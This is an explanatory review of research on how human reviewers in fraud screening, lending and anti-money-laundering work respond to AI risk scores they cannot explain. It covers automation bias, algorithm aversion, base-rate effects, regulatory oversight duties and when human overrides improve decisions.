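# How human reviewers respond to AI risk flags they cannot explain

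## What is a reviewer asked to do with an AI risk flag?

Banks, lenders, online merchants and public agencies use statistical models to pick out transactions, loan applications and benefit claims that may be fraudulent, criminal or likely to end in a loss. The models usually produce a risk score. Software often approves or rejects a case by itself if the score is very low or very high, and flags the cases in between for a person to review. Compliance departments mostly call these flags "alerts". The reviewer who decides the case may be a fraud analyst, a loan officer, a money-laundering investigator or a caseworker in a benefits office.

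Reviewers tend to know the cases but not how the model works. A fraud analyst can recognise a delivery address that does not fit the customer, but usually has no training in machine learning and may be unable to say why one order scored 560 and another 460. Psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers have all studied how reviewers respond to such flags, because the case for involving a person depends on it. A reviewer who accepts every flag adds little but delay, and one who ignores them all wastes whatever information the scores contain.

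### One order through a fraud system

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large, unnamed e-commerce merchant and describe its fraud-screening system in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. When a customer pays by card, a random forest, a model that pools the results of many decision trees, scores the order for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves orders that score under 500 (82.1% of all transactions) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts decide on orders with scores in between, called the review band (roughly 14.7%). The merchant's own rules of thumb also send analysts some orders from outside the band, which make up 6.2% of the transactions in the dataset.

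Suppose the order scores 560. An analyst opens it and sees the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the location of the customer's internet address, the type of browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who does further research or contacts the customer. Escalation is much more likely to produce the right answer but takes far more time. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment on this workflow, decisions took between 51 and 79 seconds on average, depending on what the screen showed, with ten minutes added for each escalated order. About 15% of the transactions in the band were fraudulent.

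The analyst's two possible mistakes have different costs. If the analyst approves a fraudulent order, the real cardholder disputes the charge, and the merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. A site with lax checks also attracts more fraud and risks penalties. If the analyst declines an honest order, the customer can try another card, but the merchant may lose the sale and may lose the customer for good. After consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of an approved fraud at three times the order's value. They set the cost of a declined honest order at 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the order.

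On a $100 order, approving a fraud loses $300 and declining an honest order loses $80. An analyst who cares only about expected losses and cannot escalate should therefore decline once the chance of fraud passes about 21%, where the expected loss is about $63 either way (0.21 × $300 and 0.79 × $80). So an analyst can be right to decline an order that is probably honest, though someone who only counts correct and incorrect verdicts would often mark that decision as an error.

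### Loans and money-laundering alerts

Loan officers and money-laundering investigators do similar work under different conditions. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed staff at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. At one bank, a model marks mortgages with traffic-light colours for middle-office employees. The model is a simple logistic regression on about ten variables, and it runs beside older systems built on business rules. A mortgage file contains much more to read than a card order, and reviewers are not expected to decide within a minute. Money-laundering analysts at another of the banks consult an even wider range of material, checking each alert against many data sources outside the detection models.

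Feedback also comes more slowly in lending and money-laundering work than in card fraud. A merchant finds out about a missed fraud when the cardholder complains. A lender finds out about a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, which may be years after the decision, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In money-laundering work, the bank passes its suspicion to the authorities, who run any investigation into whether the customer laundered money. So a fraud analyst has some chance of learning from experience where the model goes wrong, a loan officer has less, and a bank's money-laundering investigator may have almost none.

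A bad loan loses the lender money and can leave the borrower with a debt they can't afford, while a wrongful refusal may deprive someone of a home. A false money-laundering alert mostly wastes hours of work, but it also intrudes somewhat on an innocent customer's affairs. Missing a real case leaves a crime unreported and can put the bank in breach of the law.

Many compliance alerts come from rules rather than machine learning. One bank in the study by Kuiper and colleagues used to monitor transactions with rules alone and has since added several models alongside them. One filters false positives out of the rules' output, another scores customers for suspicion, and a third detects anomalies without labelled examples. The bank's models gave its analysts more information about what made a situation suspicious, including the most relevant features, than the rule-based systems did. A rule-based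 alert is therefore not necessarily better explained, even though it is easy to state that a payment crossed a threshold.

### Four ways in which a flag can be unexplained

In the simplest case, the reviewer gets a score with no explanation. The analyst reviewing the order that scored 560 can see the whole transaction but has to guess which part of it raised the score.

Sometimes a reviewer gets a reason for the flag but cannot make sense of it. The reason is usually a feature attribution, a list of the inputs that pushed the score up or down and by how much. One Dutch bank gives its money-laundering investigators lists produced by SHAP, a widely used method of this kind. Kuiper and colleagues observe that such tools add information about how a model operates but do not settle how to make it understandable to a particular person. People at the banks and the supervisors also described a change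 of mindset, from thresholds that a customer either crosses or does not to probabilities spread over many features. The banks train their investigators to read model output, and Kuiper and colleagues count this training as a form of explanation.

A reviewer may also understand a reason but have no way to check it. "The shipping address raised the score" is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the address data are accurate, whether the pattern has meant fraud before, or whether the address really drove the score. The fraud analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed asked for this kind of context, such as how the highlighted features fitted past decisions and whether they reflected accurate information. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a correct prediction can come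 with an incorrect explanation, and the reverse, so a plausible reason is weak evidence that the flag is right.

Finally, an organisation may withhold the reasons on purpose. The Dutch bank with the traffic-light model gave its middle-office employees no detailed view of how the model reached its results, because it wanted to prevent gaming. Someone who knows which of the ten variables turns an application from red to green could adjust the application to get a green. The bank could have explained the model, since a logistic regression is among the easier models to explain. A better explanation method would not help these employees unless the bank changed its policy, just as a fuller list of features would do little for an investigator who cannot understand the list already provided.

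### Why most flags can be false when the model is good

The quality of a model and the quality of its flags are separate matters, and the base rate, the share of cases that really are bad, connects them. Take 100,000 cases of which 100 are bad. A model catches 90% of the bad ones, which makes 90 correct flags. It wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900, which makes 1,998 false ones. The reviewers receive 2,088 flags in all, and 90 of them, or 4.3%, are right. That last figure is the model's precision. In general, with base rate *p*, detection rate *d* and false-flag rate *f*,

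precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This model is capable by most standards. It classifies about 98% of all cases correctly, and its flag raises the probability that a case is bad from 0.1% to 4.3%, a factor of 43. But the reviewer still sees about 22 innocent cases for each bad one. Catching all 100 bad cases would raise precision only to 4.8%, while halving the rate of false flags to 1% would raise it to 8.3%. This is why a filter on false positives, like the one at the Dutch bank, is appealing.

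A reviewer who dismissed all 2,088 flags unread would be right 95.7% of the time but would miss every bad case the model had found. Precision this low also means long runs of false alerts, whose effects on attention are a separate subject. The analyst's task is easier in the merchant's review band, where 15% of orders are fraudulent. It is easier still in an experiment where half the cases are fraudulent, but that is also less like the real job.

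### Following the model, departing from it, and relying on it well

Two opposite tendencies come up throughout the research. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output too much weight and to discount evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Appropriate reliance lies between them and means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis set out the standard classification, which has four possible outcomes for a single decision.

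| | Reviewer follows the model | Reviewer departs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, which algorithm aversion can produce |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance, which automation bias can produce | Appropriate reliance, a justified override |

The table's cells describe outcomes, and the two biases are possible causes of them. When a tired analyst approves a fraud that the model also missed, that is over-reliance by the table's definition, but the analyst may simply have overlooked something anyone could miss. To show a bias, a researcher needs a pattern over many cases and some idea of what the same people would have decided without the model.

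Organisations often track how frequently their reviewers agree with the system, since that figure is easy to collect. It combines agreement with correct and incorrect advice, the left-hand column of the table, so it measures neither bias nor appropriate reliance. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no recommendations in 100 cases and is right in 80, and three reviewers each agree with it 80 times. Anna follows it in exactly the 80 cases where it is right and makes 100 correct decisions. Ben agrees more or less at random, following 64 of the correct recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones, and makes 68 correct decisions. Carla follows all 20 wrong recommendations and only 60 of the correct ones, and makes 60 correct decisions.

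A second difficulty is that even an employer who knew the true answer in every case could not tell whether a reviewer who agreed with a correct flag had relied on the model or reached the same view alone. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants to decide unaided, then showed them the advice and let them revise their answer. Researchers can then count how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often people who began right kept their answer despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance). Everyday review work seldom records an unaided judgment, because analysts see a case only after it has been flagged, and they see the score from the start.

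Risk flags fit the table imperfectly in other ways. A score of 560 in the merchant's system means that the case is doubtful, not that it should be approved or refused, so a researcher has to decide what counts as "following" it. Escalating a case also fits neither column. And where precision is 4.3%, a reviewer who clears nineteen out of twenty flags may be responding correctly to the evidence, although a manager who looks only at the override rate could take this for aversion.

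### Working reviewers and lay participants

Most of what researchers know about reliance comes from studying people who do not review cases for a living. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used lay participants, many of them crowd workers paid to do small online tasks. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, and seven used a simulated AI. About half of the papers acknowledge the limits of recruiting laypeople for tasks outside their expertise.

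Lay participants are poor stand-ins for fraud analysts. They lack the knowledge that lets an analyst notice something odd in an order and so catch the model's mistakes. They also lack an analyst's expectations about how common fraud is, they have no merchant's losses to consider, and some put in little effort. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that researchers often give them a substitute task, such as predicting the model's output, and that success at this does not predict success at the real decision.

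Studies of working reviewers have the opposite weakness. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three professional analysts, so even though each worked through many transactions, it is hard to tell a general effect from one person's habits. A large experiment on lay participants can show that a psychological tendency exists and how a design change shifts it. Judging how strong the tendency is at a bank's compliance desk requires evidence from compliance desks, and there is much less of that.

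### What a reviewer must be able to justify

Some reviewers must explain their decisions to people outside their organisation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, and a bank that files a suspicious-activity report must include a narrative of what happened and why it looks suspicious. A risk score alone does not meet either requirement. In the Netherlands, lending standards provide the reason for most consumer loan refusals, according to Kuiper and colleagues.

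The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. The article mentions automation bias by name but has no similar warning about algorithm aversion.

*Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so it covers a loan officer's model but generally not a bank's fraud model. The law firm William Fry notes that if any function of a system is on the list, the whole system counts as high-risk. The list also includes public benefits, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance extends this to software that flags possible fraud in benefit applications for a human case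 handler. The list does not name money-laundering monitoring, and EMA (2025), a trade body for electronic-money firms, asked for the fraud exception to cover it.

These oversight duties do not bind anyone yet. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, they apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use before then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

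## When do reviewers follow a flag they cannot explain?

Reviewers who get a flag they cannot explain could still ignore the score and judge the case file alone. They might go along with the score instead for three main reasons. The score may pull their own estimate towards it. They may decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Or they may think it safer for themselves to agree with the system than to contradict it.

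Each explanation predicts different behaviour. Anchoring is the tendency of people who see a number before making an estimate to end up too close to it. Anchored reviewers should move towards the score whether or not it is accurate, even if checking is easy and nobody will blame them for a mistake. Reviewers who want to save effort should follow more flags and check less when they know the model is accurate or when checking takes a long time. If reviewers are protecting themselves, their decisions should depend on who has to explain a departure from the flag and who takes the blame for a missed fraud. They might follow a flag they privately think is wrong, which anchored reviewers would not do.

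A missing reason could strengthen all of these. An analyst who knows that the shipping address raised an order's score can check it and discount the score if there is an innocent explanation. Without the reason, the analyst has to go through the whole order, doesn't know how far to discount the score, and has nothing specific to write down in defence of a different decision. The experiments on deference mostly vary whether people see a score, how accurate it is, or how much work it takes to correct, so they show how people treat advice but provide less evidence of how much a missing reason adds.

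### Does a score pull the reviewer's estimate?

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 732 lay participants for a loan task through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant read short profiles of 40 borrowers, drawn from a set of 300 real loans, and estimated each one's chance of default. The profiles included facts such as income, credit score and interest rate. Some participants saw only the profiles, while others also saw a model's predictions. Everyone could earn a bonus for accurate estimates.

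To measure how far the model moved people, Green and Chen compared each estimate with the average estimate for the same borrower from participants who had not seen the model:

influence = (*estimate* − *unaided average*) / (*model's prediction* − *unaided average*).

If unaided participants estimate a borrower's risk at 40%, the model predicts 20%, and a participant who has seen that prediction answers 30%, the model's influence is 0.5. An influence of 0 means the participant ignored the model, and 1 means they copied it.

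Seeing the model's prediction raised participants' average score from 0.757 to 0.802, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model alone scored 0.823. But participants who saw only the prediction gave it no more weight when it was good than when it was poor. In a parallel task, 1,156 participants estimated whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. Among those who saw only the prediction, better predictions had less influence. Across both tasks and five ways of presenting the model, better predictions had more influence in only one case, when loan predictions came with an explanation.

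That looks like anchoring, since people seem to move towards the model's number regardless of its quality. But the measure of quality can give a sound estimate a low score. If the model gives a borrower a 30% chance of default, the prediction scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults, though the estimate could be sound in either case. The borrower's profile may contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases, so participants who gave the model the same weight in both may have done as well as anyone could.

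Some of the shift towards the model's predictions also came from learning. One group wrote down an estimate for each borrower before seeing the model's prediction and could then revise it. Even their first estimates scored 0.799, better than the 0.757 of people who never saw the model's predictions. They had evidently learned from earlier predictions how often borrowers default. A shift towards a score can therefore come from anchoring or from sensible use of new information, and the two look the same in a single case.

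A second experiment measured people's risk estimates separately from their decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) studied 2,140 lay participants, 1,100 of whom assessed applicants for government home-improvement loans. These loans exist partly to help people on low incomes, so refusing every risky applicant would defeat that purpose. One group estimated each applicant's risk of default, and another approved or rejected applications. About half of each group saw a model's prediction.

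The model lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate. But the rejection rate barely changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Green and Chen calculated that it would have fallen to about 15% if the model had changed only participants' estimates. An applicant with an estimated risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of being rejected by a participant who had not seen the model's prediction and an 18.8% chance with one who had. Green and Chen conclude that seeing a risk prediction made participants more averse to risk, which cancelled the effect of the lower estimates.

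This conclusion assumes that the people who decided saw the risks much as the people who estimated them did. Only the estimators could earn a bonus for accuracy, so the deciders may have paid less attention to the score. Applicants whose estimated risk fell further also did somewhat better in the decisions, so the deciders didn't ignore the score entirely. But a score that changes a reviewer's estimate won't necessarily change the decision, at least when the score is reassuring.

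### Does a better model make reviewers less careful?

The argument about effort has a precise form in Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters who screen job applications with AI advice. His model fits risk flags just as well. A case is bad with base rate *p*. The reviewer sees a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes how informative the scores are, from 1 (worthless) upwards. By Bayes' rule, the probability *P* that the case is bad, given its score, satisfies

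*P* / (1 − *P*) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (*s* / (1 − *s*))ᵃ⁻¹.

The reviewer can accept what the score suggests or check the case, which always gives the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1 and checking subtracts *C* from that, checking is worthwhile only when the chance that the score misleads is greater than *C*, which means *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more accurate model moves *P* closer to 0 or 1 in more cases, so the reviewer checks fewer cases.

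Suppose that half the cases are bad and that a check costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. The model then gives these results:

| Accuracy of the scores alone | Cases the reviewer checks | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

Going from a 75% model to an 87.5% model makes the combined decisions worse, because the reviewer cuts back on checking faster than the scores improve. Only a much better model makes up for the reduced checking. This happens even though the reviewer in this example is unbiased. He knows exactly how good the scores are and checks whenever it is worth the effort to him, though his employer might prefer him to check more.

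The result depends heavily on the assumption that a check always gives the right answer, which is why worthless scores lead to perfect decisions in the top row. No fraud analyst's checks are that reliable. Dell'Acqua acknowledges the simplification and argues that the tension would remain if the model allowed checks to be wrong, though very poor scores would no longer lead to such good decisions.

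To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a job that needed mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which applicants met the standard. One group worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and the instructions stated which. Each recruiter decided twelve practice cases with feedback and then 32 cases without feedback, and accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

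Recruiters followed the 85% AI in about 74% of cases and the 75% AI in about 53%. Those working alone spent 20 seconds on each application, those with the 85% AI about 19, and those with the 75% AI about 30. The difference between the first two could be chance. Clicks on the sections of an application, the other measure of effort, did not differ reliably. So the better AI did not make recruiters noticeably more careless than they were on their own. The weaker AI made them slower and perhaps more careful, a milder finding than the title suggests.

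The claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions has less support. Recruiters working alone were right 72.3% of the time. The 85% AI raised that by about 2 percentage points and the 75% AI by about 3, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI also scored higher on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but that evidence is borderline (p = 0.06). The weaker AI mainly helped experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to depart from its advice.

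The participants were working professionals doing something close to their usual job, which makes this experiment more relevant to reviewers than most. However, they had been told how accurate their AI was, and few reviewers of risk flags know that. The wish to save effort can lead reviewers to defer to flags, but where nearly all flags are false, it can also lead them to dismiss flags unread.

### When disagreeing takes more work

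In the recruiter experiment, agreeing and disagreeing took the same number of clicks. In real procedures, one often takes more work than the other. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work in an experiment with 2,784 crowd workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand to control which ones were wrong. Half of the participants also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

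Participants who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. They let more wrong figures through, as people avoiding work would, but they also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right. These effects roughly cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. The difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra step could still be a bad choice for a company where missed errors do far more harm than needless corrections.

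Reviewers have an incentive to choose the decision that takes less work, which isn't always the one the model recommends. An analyst who can approve an order with one click, but must write a note to decline it, has an incentive to approve even when the risk score is high. A money-laundering investigator may need only a sentence to disagree with an alert, but has to write a long report to agree with it. Predicting deference from effort therefore requires checking how much work the review form demands for each decision.

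In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small (£0.75) or because many errors were too hard to spot. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start, rather than three correct ones, also made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the next seven. People who don't notice that early suggestions are wrong have no reason to become more careful. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did respond to the quality of their AI, but he had told them its accuracy and gave them feedback during practice.

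Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about their views on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics objected more often and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. If the AI had been right 85% of the time, the sceptics might well have been less accurate than those with favourable views.

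### When disagreeing is riskier than agreeing

When a reviewer approves a flagged loan that later defaults, there is a record that they ignored a warning. A reviewer who rejects a sound applicant because of a flag can cite the flag, and no one learns that the applicant would have repaid. If reviewers are protecting themselves, they should therefore be more likely to follow a warning than a reassurance, and most likely to follow the AI when their employer requires them to explain disagreeing with it but not agreeing.

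*Trust, automation bias and aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021), a review of research relevant to credit scoring, lists three causes of automation bias: handing over responsibility, wanting to save mental effort, and believing that computers analyse better than people. In one of its examples, police officers using a system that predicts where crime will occur take the recommended route without challenging it, because they would otherwise have to justify leaving a fixed procedure. In another, caseworkers at a Pennsylvania child-welfare agency tended to adjust their own risk estimates towards a model's, although they were free to disagree with it.

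The police case fits self-protection well, but the officers may just be avoiding work, since a justification takes time to write. The caseworkers' behaviour is even harder to interpret, because they may have feared blame, anchored on the score, or believed that the model used information they didn't have. Gsenger and Strle don't report how often either system was wrong or what the officers and caseworkers would have decided without it.

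Judges' use of risk scores offers some evidence that people heed warnings more than reassurances. Green and Chen (2019) describe how judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode scores that recommended releasing a defendant before trial. Judges can expect public criticism if someone they release commits a crime, whereas unnecessary detention rarely makes the news. Yet the lay participants in the home-improvement experiment also failed to act on reassuring scores, even though nobody could have blamed them, so fear of blame may contribute to caution but isn't necessary for it.

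None of these experiments could test whether reviewers follow flags to protect themselves, because no participant had a job or reputation at stake in the decision. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would make fewer corrections if rejecting an AI's credit recommendation required extra documentation. Such a study would be closer to real review work, but officers might make fewer corrections either to avoid the effort of writing a justification or to avoid being criticized for it. To separate these motives, a researcher would have to keep the paperwork the same and vary only whether a manager reads it.

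### Does frequent agreement show bias?

Two competent judges who never communicate will often agree because both are usually right, so reviewers' near-constant agreement with a system is not enough to show automation bias, though people often infer it from that. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right about 72% of the time when working alone. If their mistakes were independent of those of the AI, which was right 85% of the time, they would have agreed with it in about 65% of cases without seeing its advice (0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.15). They actually agreed with it in 74%, so most of the agreement can be explained without automation bias.

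In that experiment, recruiters with the almost perfect AI had the highest agreement of any group, following it in about 85% of cases. They still relied on it too little, because they were wrong nearly every time they departed from it.

Even the recruiters who supposedly stopped paying attention seem to have lost more accuracy by distrusting the AI than by trusting it. When the AI was right 85% of the time, they followed it in about 74% of cases and made the correct decision in about 74%. For both figures to hold, they must have rejected roughly 18 correct recommendations in every 100 cases and accepted only about 7 wrong ones. This is a rough calculation from averages. For the weaker AI, it implies that recruiters accepted just one in twenty of its mistakes, which is hard to believe because they got more than a quarter of cases wrong on their own. But no plausible rounding would reverse the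 result for the better AI, since always following it would have given 85% correct decisions.

The experiments differ a good deal in how often the advice was wrong and in whether they report separately what people did with it.

| Experiment | When the AI was wrong | Separate results for right and wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, estimates of default | Real model; a probability proves good or poor only with hindsight | In part: relates influence to the quality of each prediction |
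| Green and Chen, loan decisions | As above | No: compares decisions with and without the model |
| Dell’Acqua, recruiters | About 15% or 25% of cases, depending on the AI; almost never in one group | No: gives overall rates of following and accuracy |
| Beck and colleagues, emissions figures | Four of the seven scored cases, planted by the researchers | Yes |

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Green and Chen (2020) cite research in which experts overrode some wrong predictions, and other research in which wrong predictions made experts' judgements worse.

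Even someone who accepts a wrong suggestion may not be deferring to it. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of the figures with a spelling or digit error and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Many of them probably didn't know the rules well enough to see a problem, and might have picked the same wrong figure from the table without the suggestion. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they cannot tell how many wrong figures participants accepted because the AI suggested them.

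## When do reviewers override the model, and are they right to?

Reviewers also override the model, and an employer who gives them the final say presumably wants them to do so sometimes. An override can improve on the model's prediction in two ways. The reviewer may have information that the model lacks, for example that a customer with alarming accounts has just signed a large contract. Or the reviewer may have the same information but recognise a kind of case that the model predicts poorly. A reviewer with neither advantage is in effect overriding at random, which adds errors whenever the model is right more than half the time.

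### How many overrides have to be right?

Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer overrides 6 of the wrong ones and 8 of the 90 right ones. Her overrides correct 6 errors and create 8, so she ends up with 12 wrong decisions instead of the 10 she would have had by accepting every recommendation.

She is actually fairly good at spotting the model's mistakes. She overrode 60% of the wrong recommendations and about 9% of the right ones, a ratio of nearly seven to one. But right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a low rate of needless overrides costs more than she gains. If *e* is the model's error rate, *h* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides and *g* the share of right ones that she overrides, then

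error rate after review = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*g*.

This is lower than *e* only if *h*/*g* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. The better the model, the harder it is to meet that condition. The same reviewer would get these results with three different models:

| Model's errors per 100 cases | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
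| 2 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 9.5 |

A reviewer who improved an old model's decisions can make a new model's decisions worse without changing her habits. Her overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right, and 6 of her 14 were. Her employer might raise that share by asking her to look again before she overrides.

The threshold changes if some errors cost more than others. On the merchant's $100 orders described earlier, approving a fraud costs $300 and declining an honest order costs $80. Suppose all 14 of the reviewer's overrides turned approvals into refusals. The 6 right ones save $1,800 and the 8 wrong ones cost $640, so the merchant gains even though the reviewer makes more mistakes than the model. Refusing an order against the model's advice saves money if she is right more than 21% of the time, the threshold worked out earlier, while approving one against its advice saves money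 only if she is right more than 79% of the time.

According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), people usually misjudge when and how to override an algorithm's recommendation, and American judges who override one typically make worse decisions as a result. The first claim rests partly on Green and Chen's experiments, in which laypeople assessed strangers from only a short profile. They had no private knowledge to add, whereas a lender who deals with a borrower every month may know a lot that the algorithm doesn't.

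### Knowledge the model lacks

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether lenders' own knowledge helps, in a field experiment with 428 companies that give trade credit, meaning they deliver goods and let the customer pay later. The companies subscribe to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer's likelihood of paying on time and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the companies got a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. An email and a webinar encouraged them to use it if they had information of their own. The other half saw only the recommendation, and neither group knew about the experiment.

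Lenders without the slider could still depart from the model's recommended limits. Before the experiment, the amounts that companies lent differed from those limits by 62% on average. The slider made departures easier to document, because it changed the limit in the Credit2B report itself, and many companies require that report in the loan file. The experiment therefore compares lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, rather than human decisions with the model's.

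After the slider appeared, departures from the recommended limits grew 18% more among the companies that had it than among the others. These companies didn't lend more in total, but made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved some credit from the safest customers to those with lower scores. Even so, their payment defaults fell 13% more than the other group's over the next two months. The defaults Costello and colleagues counted here were only bills that became up to 30 days late, but the slider group's customers also became less likely to end up with a collection agency.

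The improvement came from private firms with no public accounts and no presence on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. For listed companies, and for private firms that used social media, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. We would expect this if the lenders' advantage was private knowledge, because the model has the least information about firms that leave few public traces. Lenders were also more likely to have written comments about the customers on whom they differed most from the model. One such comment records that a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

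Where many suppliers competed for a customer, the slider made payment worse. Yet total orders grew 68% more at suppliers with the slider than at those without it. Suppliers with the slider may have knowingly accepted late payers to win business. If so, an override could be right for the company even if it was wrong as a prediction of payment. But the order figures cover each supplier's whole business, so they don't show that the extra orders came from the riskier customers.

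Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. Credit2B's system also kept no record of how lenders moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues had to infer its use from the amounts lent. They did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, though they based their choice on earlier theory.

### Loan officers who reverse most of the AI's refusals

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on a longer record and gives more detail about what the reviewers knew. It analyses a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. An AI made all the company's lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought in loan officers, partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates limited how much more the AI could charge risky borrowers. The AI now uses over 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, an amount,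 an interest rate and a term. A randomly assigned officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the decision and records the reasons.

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 and found that the officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of those loans. The officers also lent more than the AI suggested (about 162,000 yuan on average, against 127,000), for longer and at lower interest. The loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 on the AI's terms.

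The officers' changes added an average of 0.21 yuan of profit per 100 yuan borrowed. The effect varied widely (standard deviation 6.16 yuan), and the changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. Chen and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the changes that raised profit from those that reduced it.

Officers added more value when their notes contained soft information, facts that are hard to record in a database. One officer wrote that a borrower's son supported the business and might help repay the loan. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation that was now finished. Officers may also write more about borrowers they already feel sure of, so whatever made them sure could account for some of the benefit.

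Officers added less when they had a personal or career interest in the decision, such as when the borrower came from their home province or applied through staff in remote regions, whom officers rarely visit and therefore supervise less closely. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than usual by that time of day. The company encourages officers to compete by displaying everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

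Chen and colleagues use two signs of algorithm aversion. One is that officers depart far from the AI's output when the borrower also has loans elsewhere, which would be unwise because the AI is suited to such complicated situations. The other is that some officers ask for documents the AI has already processed. As signs of fatigue, the study uses busy hours and the working days around holidays. The table shows how much each circumstance changed the officers' added profit, in yuan per 100 yuan borrowed.

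| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long notes | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Notes on business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Notes on family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Notes explaining lawsuits or odd cash flows | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
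| Application from a remote region | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind on approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busy hour | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Day around a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

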